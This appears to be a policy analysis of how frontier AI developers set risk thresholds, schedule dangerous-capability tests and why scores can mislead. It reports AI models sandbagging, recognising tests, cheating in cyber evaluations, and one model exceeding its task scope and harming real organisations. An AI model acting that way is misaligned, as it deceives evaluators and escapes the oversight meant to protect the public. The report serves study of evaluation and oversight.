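The two sets of scores also give different impressions of how alarming the year's progress was. An alert set at 50% would have gone off on the high-school-level challenges but not on Cybench, although both test hacking and both sets of results came from Anthropic's models. By the end of the year the easier set was close to saturation, so it could provide little further warning. Cybench still had plenty of room for higher scores, but a developer relying on it alone would have had to decide whether a score of one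 third was high enough to cause concern.

### Yellow lines and red lines

A group led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory used a different design in its July 2025 risk report, with two lines for each type of risk. The yellow line is an early-warning indicator, and the red line marks a level of risk that the group considers intolerable. The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control the release. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

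Like Google's alert threshold, the yellow line comes before the serious level, but a model that crosses it already needs tighter controls. When a model crosses Google's threshold, the company examines it more closely and then decides what to do. The yellow line therefore leaves a developer less room to explain a result away, but setting it too low does more harm, since a harmless model would face restrictions.

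The group applied its lines to models from several developers. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the zones were clearly defined, but the group still could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It said it would need more detailed threat modelling to assess them further.

### Why there is no agreed score

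Nobody knows at what score on a biology or hacking test the risk becomes serious. To find out, researchers would need cases in which models of differing ability had led to differing amounts of harm, and they have no such record for mass-casualty weapons. Cyberattacks leave far more evidence, but test results are still hard to convert into an amount of damage. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, did not convert their model's score into money saved by an attacker.

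Companies can set numerical thresholds when they can observe the outcome directly, as Anthropic has done for automated AI research. One way for its models to reach that threshold is for AI progress to run at double the rate the company would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. Measuring this is difficult, but a developer can at least observe its own research speeding up, whereas it has no comparable way to observe a rise in the probability of a biological attack.

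Developers also haven't settled how much harm a warning level should guard against. In OpenAI's main framework, the harm that counts starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the two documents describe the dangerous abilities in almost the same words. If OpenAI had set its thresholds by working out what ability each level of harm requires, the smaller harm should have produced a lower threshold. Google puts no figure on either "severe" or "significant".

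The thresholds still rule out some models and help testers decide what to look for, but a developer can't tell from their wording whether 30% on a particular test is acceptable.

### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

A developer can set the warning level at a number, even a somewhat arbitrary one, or leave the decision to people who look at all the evidence. The best argument for a number is that the developer picks it before knowing the result. Once the launch is near, people who want to release the model can usually find some fault in a worrying test. Publishing the number also lets outsiders check whether the developer kept to it. Numbers also suit automated tests, which OpenAI says it needs because it now releases models more often.

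The weakness of a numerical warning level is that it is tied to one test. If the answers leak into the training data, or better tools raise every model's score, the number no longer indicates the same capability as when the company chose it. Experts can allow for this, and they can also weigh evidence that has no score, such as what a specialist saw the model do to a well-protected system. OpenAI relied on expert-led assessments as well as benchmarks when it rated Astra, and it built a new test because it suspected that an existing one was contaminated.

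Anthropic has moved towards using judgement to decide when a model has passed a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy tied defined capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic now says that AI is developing too rapidly for it to give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead, which leaves them free to use whatever evidence is best at the time. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Google also admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

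OpenAI combines the two methods. It gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model's capability is not High or Critical and recommend no further action. If the scores are higher, the group can declare the threshold crossed or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by experts or a laboratory study by an outside body. The final determination rests on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

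OpenAI says some tests can help rule out a capability, but a model that does well on them has not necessarily reached the threshold. That seems the right way to use a crude test, provided the test is easier than the real task.

Much still depends on where OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds, but the main text of its framework does not list them, so a reader of that text can't judge whether they are sensible or notice if the company later raises them. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the advisory group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

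Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. This could happen through national regulation. In the short term, Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards bodies could review these cases under voluntary arrangements.

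## How laboratories choose tests for a new model generation

A developer that has set its thresholds still has to decide which models to test against them, when, and how thoroughly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its member companies do this. The quickest assessments take days, while the most realistic ones use so many resources that repeating them for every model may not be feasible. Companies therefore use less demanding tests to decide which models need the more demanding ones.

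The cheapest check compares a new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, the company can infer that it adds no danger there. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment, and it is usually enough for models behind the frontier. If the result is inconclusive, testers move to a bottleneck assessment, which examines a skill that experts believe is an obstacle for attackers, such as laboratory technique. If the model seems to remove every obstacle the testers can identify, they may run a threat simulation, a safe imitation of a large part of the attack. In biology, this may be an uplift trial with human participants.

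Real assessments are less orderly than this, and companies may run several kinds at once. The first comparison is still very important, because a model that passes it may not be examined more closely. General benchmark scores tend to rise with specialised skills, but the Forum acknowledges that a model can match its predecessor overall and still improve in a narrow area that matters to an attacker.

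### Before training

Laboratories do much of the choosing before the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers with scattered research groups exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, measured in arithmetic operations. They do not exempt specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. For larger projects, researchers and testers judge together whether a training run is likely to produce a jump in ability. They consider whether the company plans the model as its next flagship, whether the design or training algorithm has improved, what kinds of data the model will handle and how much computing power it will use.

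If testers expect a model to be much more capable than the best existing models, they may write new threat models before training begins. They can then recommend closer monitoring, extra safeguards or changes to the training data. Some developers also write down their questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before they test, which makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result later.

OpenAI decides what to test partly based on its existing safeguards. Its framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. That includes every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even one that only employees will use. A change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights, can also require a new assessment.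 Smaller models that OpenAI derives from one it has already cleared ordinarily need no further assessment. When it is unclear whether a model needs one, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

Under this rule, a company that has built High-level safeguards for biology has less reason to keep testing whether each new model has High capability. It can assume so and look for signs of Critical capability instead. This saves effort, but only if the old safeguards work as well on the new model as on the one they were built for.

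OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones and uses them as indicators for both kinds of weapon, because biological threats could do more harm. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a biology score predicts what a model can do in chemistry.

How early a company needs test results depends on the threat. Amateurs can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so the Frontier Model Forum thinks testing for that risk can wait until close to release. But a model that acts on its own could do damage while still in the laboratory, and a capable foreign government could steal a model's weights during training, so testing for these dangers just before release is too late.

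### While the model is training

During training, developers look for leading indicators, which are easy-to-run measurements that may show a jump in ability early. They can track scores on general benchmarks, or how well the model predicts text, and compare the results with the pattern of earlier generations. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers had begun building dashboards to track these measurements in real time, though this was not yet established practice. A sharp rise in a risky area may warrant immediate testing and tighter security for the rest of the training run. An unexpectedly low score may also warrant a closer look, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

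Some developers break a hard task into component skills or give partial credit, so a model that completes four of six steps scores higher than one that completes none. Testing too early can be misleading, because a model that hasn't been through the later stages of training may do badly on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its underlying ability.

Companies once tried to use fixed triggers to decide when to test. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the draft. The policy Anthropic used from May 2025 set the trigger at a fourfold increase. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a model improves as much as it would have from four times the computing power, its effective compute has risen fourfold, whatever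 the cause. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI's rule would have required at least four rounds of tests, compared with two under Anthropic's.

Anthropic's second trigger was based on the calendar. After a model is trained, people keep improving its performance with better prompts, extra training or software that lets it use tools. Anthropic had no way to express those gains as effective compute, so it required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth had accumulated. Ideally, the assessment and the decision that followed would take about a month. If a model came out just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

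With such rules, nobody has to argue, as a launch approaches, about whether a model seems different enough to test. But the rules proved awkward to keep. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had used the extra time to get better performance out of the model. In response, it extended the interval to six months in October 2024 so that testers would not have to rush. The reason is sensible, but doubling the interval was a large change to make after a three-day overrun.

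Compute also became a poorer guide to when a model needed testing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule that requires testing only when compute doubles could miss such an improvement. Testing every six months would also be slow, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after publishing the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026.

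The current rules leave more to judgement. If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company selects a version to assess during development. Google checks for material change after each post-training run and also assesses versions "as appropriate" throughout development.

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has been moving toward requiring safety evidence earlier in a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a full safety case. Its November paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats research, internal use and external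 release as separate stages with their own protections. If OpenAI follows through, starting or resuming a training run will require the kind of evidence that once came mainly before a launch.

### Before release

Google conducts a full assessment, built around its early-warning evaluations, before the first external release of a new frontier model. It can make an exception for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

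A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. To judge whether it could, staff may run lighter versions of the early-warning evaluations, including the automated benchmarks. A large improvement in writing poetry, for example, would not require a new full assessment. Google compares each version with the last one that went through the relevant assessment, so small gains that are not material alone add up until they are large enough to count.

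OpenAI runs its full set of automated tests on every covered model before release. Staff compile the scores, along with anything that might affect their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group then decides whether the scores are enough or whether to request a deep dive.

OpenAI uses these slower investigations, which it calls deep dives, partly to check whether its automated tests are still good proxies for the dangerous ability. If experts find that a model can do much more than its scores suggested, the company should stop trusting those scores for later models too. OpenAI describes the deep dives as "periodic" but sets no interval. The advisory group decides when to request one, even for a model whose automated scores suggest it may be nearing Critical.

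The Frontier Model Forum suggests running the most realistic simulations periodically, because they are so expensive, to measure the general level of risk, then applying the findings to other, representative models. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if it finds something worrying. A large human trial would be difficult to fit between two releases eight weeks apart. Reusing an earlier trial's result is practical, but if models improve quickly, a trial of last year's model will tend to understate the risk from this year's.

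Anthropic now publishes much of its risk analysis separately from individual releases, in a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic still publishes system cards with new models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

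Risks from biological and chemical weapons do not trigger the internal rule. That fits the view that amateurs can't misuse a model they can't access, but it puts less emphasis on the possibility that someone steals the model's weights. Neither trigger covers cyberattacks because Anthropic has no threshold for them, though the policy doesn't stop the company from analysing them.

The trigger for public releases also uses a moving baseline. Because a system card counts as public analysis, each new card can raise the level the next model must exceed "significantly". A series of modest improvements might therefore never require an extra analysis. The regular reports reduce this risk, since no model should go much more than six months without appearing in one.

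Senior leaders make the final decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. At OpenAI, the advisory group sends its recommendations to the company's leadership. The Forum reports that most developers keep their testers in a separate team from the people who build the models. This protects the test results from the builders' influence, though the executives who receive the results are also responsible for the launch.

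### After release

A company may finish some of its testing after people have started using the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that put precautionary safeguards in place, release the model to a limited group and continue detailed assessments. If the results are bad, they can tighten the safeguards or withdraw access. The Forum points out that this approach works for risks that grow gradually but gives little protection against sudden, severe harm. The approach isn't an option for a model with published weights, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

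Even a thorough assessment goes out of date. OpenAI regards any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools or techniques, and says it reassesses its evaluations as methods change. Google draws on what it learns from monitoring its released products. Anthropic's 2025 policy tried to account in advance for improvements that a moderately resourced group might make to a stolen or customised model in the months after the assessment.

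A new product can change what a model can do even if the model itself stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix on dots, its always-on personal agents, to the model's system card. OpenAI (2026) describes dots as powered by Astra and built on existing abilities. But an agent that runs continuously can attempt longer tasks than a chatbot that waits for each instruction, so an assessment of the chatbot alone would be incomplete.

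Developers can also change tests after a model's release. On 22 September, OpenAI noted in the same change log that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Keeping the old results beside the new ones is good practice, because if a developer replaces a test and reports only the new score, readers can't tell whether the model or the test changed.

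### When a test wears out

The Frontier Model Forum wants comparison tests to track broader ability, give similar results when questions are reworded, and distinguish better models from worse ones. Once a test is saturated, meaning that models score near its maximum, it no longer distinguishes them well, and developers usually write harder variants or look for new tasks. The Forum's examples from April 2025 were LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge that may be relevant to biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The Forum warned that such lists change quickly.

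Developers have a reason to keep a saturated test, because it can still be useful for weaker models. Suppose every flagship model scores 95% on a set of biology questions and a new budget model scores 30%. If experts still believe that nobody could give serious help with a weapon while failing those questions, the low score is good evidence that the budget model cannot give such help. The flagships' scores show only that the test can no longer rule out that danger for them.

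Anthropic has been running out of ways to rule out its thresholds for automated AI research, and its tests for them are better documented than most. Its two thresholds in 2025 were the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic decided that it could rule out both with an easier test, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because a model that couldn't do those could hardly replace a researcher. Once a model could do them, the company would have to test for the thresholds themselves.

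In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. As its test became less reliable, Anthropic therefore responded partly by writing a broader argument about risk, not only by setting a harder test. That may be the best option when nobody can devise a harder test in time, but it makes successive models difficult to compare.

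OpenAI's system cards show how quickly a laboratory's testing needs can change. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. The tests had to show that the models were below that threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the new family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Tests that only distinguished High models from weaker ones could reveal little more about them in those areas, so the useful tests were now those that could detect Critical capability. Less than two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

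Developers have to write harder tests before they build the models those tests will measure, and writing them takes expert time. If a developer waits until its best model has saturated the existing tests, it will have nothing to measure the next model with. The new tests can't be arbitrarily hard either, because a test that every current model fails completely gives no more information about progress than one they all pass. Graduated difficulty and partial credit help testers track progress towards a task that no model can finish yet.

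Replacing a test can also bring a company into conflict with its own policy. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for measuring how well models work on their own, and the company later replaced them with tasks it considered better evidence. It reported this as one of the cases in which it had fallen short of the letter of its requirements, because the policy could be read as requiring an amendment as well. This helps explain why developers now avoid naming tests in their policies, although naming them made the substitution visible.

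### Forecasting the next generation

A company that writes tests before they are needed has to guess what the next model will be able to do. It usually starts with scaling trends, which describe how a model's general performance changes with the resources used to train it. Anthropic planned to use data from fields relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its testers also had to forecast how much techniques for using the model would improve and how the model would score on the same tests in the next round. The company called these estimates informal and the underlying methods open research questions.

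Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer: tests should give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold scale-up away from danger. Anthropic later admitted that, in one area, it had not designed its evaluations to establish this buffer because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk at the time, since abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

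Progress has since become less regular. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included a record of its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. A company that had planned its tests in 2025 by extending the earlier trend would probably have expected models to reach this level of general ability much later than they did.

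Pretraining loss is a useful early warning because developers can measure it before the model is finished, and before anyone has trained it to use tools or follow instructions. But it is an average over a lot of text, so two models with the same loss could differ in the few skills that matter for an attack. Later training can also add abilities that the loss doesn't reflect. Lower loss on code is at least relevant to hacking, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

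The Frontier Model Forum similarly concluded in 2025 that developers could not yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark would translate into real-world ability, but that a large departure from the historical pattern could still be informative. A company can use such forecasts to prepare for a stronger model, but not to identify which threshold it will cross. Some forecasts about a single field have been more specific. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI expected its next models to reach High in biology, though that forecast covered a broad level of ability rather than a particular skill.

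The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a bad forecast can undermine safeguards. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, monitoring was not running on the model responsible because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says it had concentrated monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that monitors only where it expects danger can leave a model unmonitored if it underestimates the model's abilities.

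OpenAI also misjudged its timetable. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update its framework further before any of its models reached Critical capability. When it found in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level, it had not yet made the update.

### What companies do not disclose

Outsiders can seldom check how a company applied its published rules for choosing tests. Google's framework does not name the general benchmarks it uses to decide whether a model has changed, or say how large an improvement counts as material. OpenAI says it uses forecasts to decide whether to test a model during development, but does not explain how it makes them or how often they have been right. Anthropic replaced its threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute with the phrase "significantly more capable", and it decides for itself when a model meets that description. Its 30-day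 deadline for internal models starts when it makes that decision, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company was late.

The rules on testing in these three policies also do not require a company to explain why it dropped a test. A reader who compares two system cards may notice that a test is missing, but the cause could be saturation, leaked answers, cost or an inconvenient result. The Frontier Model Forum's report doesn't supply these explanations, because it describes practices across the field and rarely attributes them to a particular company.

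Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing the exact questions would spoil a test, and details of training runs are commercially valuable. Neither reason applies to a short note on which tests a company has retired and why, or to a comparison of last year's forecasts with this year's results.

Anthropic offers some substitutes for full publication. When it redacts part of a Risk Report, it must say so and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must commission an external review of a report's substance if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request such a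 review at other times.

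## Why a low score may not mean a model is safe

A model that solves a hacking puzzle can clearly solve puzzles of that kind, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or a confusing prompt. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability, which may be a good deal higher. Elicitation is the work of raising that bound by getting a model to show its full ability.

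A model's first score can greatly understate its ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. A later project gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of the examples on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

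### What raises a score

Testers usually start with a helpful-only model, so that refusals don't count as failures, and give it tools and a scaffold suited to the task. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models designed scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and its score rose in all 72 runs. The tasks involved working out what other people believe, which is a different skill from hacking, and scaffolds help stronger models less because those models make fewer mistakes. The result is still a reason for caution about small models, which a developer may clear after only a quick comparison with an older model.

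Testers can also let a model try again. If it succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores rose on all five benchmarks tested when six models could resubmit answers. The gains ranged from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not.

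Feedback after each attempt is realistic for many cyberattacks, because an attacker can often see at once whether something worked. But a beginner following a model's advice in a laboratory may not learn for a long time which step went wrong. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to help a hacker more than someone trying to make a weapon.

Unlike these methods, further training changes the model itself. A developer can train the model on examples of the test task and then test it again. Outside evaluators often lack the access to do this, but someone who has stolen the model's weights could.

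### How much computing time matters

The best recent measurements of elicitation concern computing time, which testers usually cap in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported on hacking tests that AISI and a company called Irregular ran with unusually large token budgets. Earlier models gained little from larger budgets because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, but models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. These newer models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

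Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. That is a little over five percentage points per doubling. At that rate, an attacker who used four times as many tokens as the testers would succeed about 11 percentage points more often.

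The effect depends heavily on the subject. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared the budgets that published tests typically allow with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
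| TerminalBench | Computer tasks using typed commands | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests already had large budgets, which helps explain their small gains. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. A larger budget may help little on questions that depend mainly on what a model knows. If so, a low-budget test of biological knowledge would be less misleading than one of hacking. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scaffold or the automated grader may have caused the flat result.

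On AISI's set of 71 hacking puzzles, by contrast, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even their scores at the cap were lower bounds on what they could do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of a larger token budget using a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had previously estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests with the smaller budget. On that trend, a sevenfold increase represents about 13 months of progress. A developer that tested with the smaller budget could therefore underestimate its model by more than a year of progress, enough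 to use up most safety buffers.

Progress across the past year's models also looked about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. A company that keeps its test budget fixed to compare generations of models may therefore see a slower rise in capability than an attacker with a larger budget would.

Cost hardly justifies the smaller budget, at least for puzzles like these. With the 50-million-token cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60. At that average, running all 71 puzzles five times each would cost about $3,550. But harder tasks need larger budgets, and when each doubling of the budget brings the same gain, each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. AISI is trying to find a way to predict a model's performance at high budgets from cheaper runs.

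### Models that underperform on purpose

Better tools and more time don't help if a model deliberately underperforms on a capability test, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes sandbagging as one way a model that recognises a test could appear less dangerous than it is.

Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI studied whether testers could detect models that deliberately underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models using their answers, their internal workings or further training. Changing the prompts did not reliably reveal the hidden ability. Further training consistently restored full performance, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, and the researchers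 recommend that developers use it.

That is encouraging, but the first team had put the behaviour in the model on purpose, and a model that developed it during ordinary training might respond differently. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that training needs correct examples. Testers can supply them for known kinds of software flaw, but not for kinds of attack that no human has thought of.

How well current models can hide what they can do is a separate question. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but it lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

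### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. AISI had tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also gives this figure.

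This finding matters more for alignment tests, which measure how a model behaves, than for capability tests. A model that suspects an alignment test can behave well, and the result will then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A capability test requires the model to do something difficult. Few such tests are disguised, and recognising a hacking puzzle as a puzzle doesn't solve it. A model that recognises a test can hide a capability only if it also decides to fail. The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, and doesn't show that it held back.

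There are fewer measurements of how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. In Anthropic's audits, a judge scored evidence from inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without that information, readers can't correct the results for the effect.

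An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test moved the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

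The experiment concerned behavior, so it is only indirect evidence about capability. But it suggests that how often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to how much awareness of being tested distorts its score. The danger would be greater in a model that was both aware of tests and inclined to deceive. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, so a model that never mentions a test may still have noticed it.

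### When an attacker has better conditions

A test can also understate the danger if the model lacks something a real attacker would have, such as internet access. AISI used to give models open internet access during cyber tests to match a real attacker's tools. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

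AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the time its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most of its work could resume, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. These changes were necessary, but a real attacker doesn't work under the same controls. If the restrictions lower a model's score, the score will understate what an attacker with open internet access could do, so evaluators need to report the restrictions along with the score.

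Attacks can also become easier after a test ends. As token prices fall, an amateur may be able to afford a token budget that only a well-funded group could afford during testing.

### When a high score is misleading

An evaluation can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. One cause is data contamination, in which test questions or answers leak into a model's training data. The model may then recall a solution it could not have worked out. McFadyen and colleagues note that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems, which would inflate both their scores and the apparent rate of progress. AISI and Irregular keep their tasks private, which guards against this.

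A model can also find the answer during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, for example by searching for existing solutions online. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published scores. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating complicates elicitation, because internet access and extra attempts bring out real ability but also give a model more opportunities to cheat.

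Generous scoring also overstates how much a model helps a user who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

Easy stand-in tasks also cause false alarms, and even a demanding exercise can give mixed results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on an exercise in which people worked on technical projects with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A test that measured only how much time the model saved would not have shown how far the plans were from working.

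False alarms can lead a company to restrict abilities that researchers and defenders need. But the company can investigate a high score and withdraw the warning if it was wrong, whereas a falsely low score gives it no reason to look further.

### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in December 2024 that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Testers have no principled way to know when they have elicited everything a model can do. A model that fails a test might still pass with a better scaffold or more training. A model that can do only parts of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material it reads while working. Testers also look only for the dangers they have thought of.

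They also doubt safety buffers, which rely on a model showing a weaker, measurable ability well before the dangerous one. A single advance might instead produce both abilities at once, leaving no warning.

The argument that a low score can't prove a capability is absent is logically hard to refute. The best reply is that a developer worried about misuse needs to know what attackers could get the model to do, not the limit of what it could ever do. The developer can give its evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model, further training and a larger budget. If the model still falls well short under those conditions, a less well-equipped attacker will probably fail too. The developer can then add a safety margin for whatever the evaluators missed.

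Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and that they could probably outperform amateurs. But they thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 were missing important threats or failing to bring out models' full abilities. AISI later found that the usual budgets for cyber tests were far too small, which supports the second concern. The same results, however, give developers a way to estimate how large a safety margin should be. A modest margin may be enough for that method of testing if the score has stopped rising as the budget grows, but if it is still rising steeply, the developer has little basis for choosing a margin.

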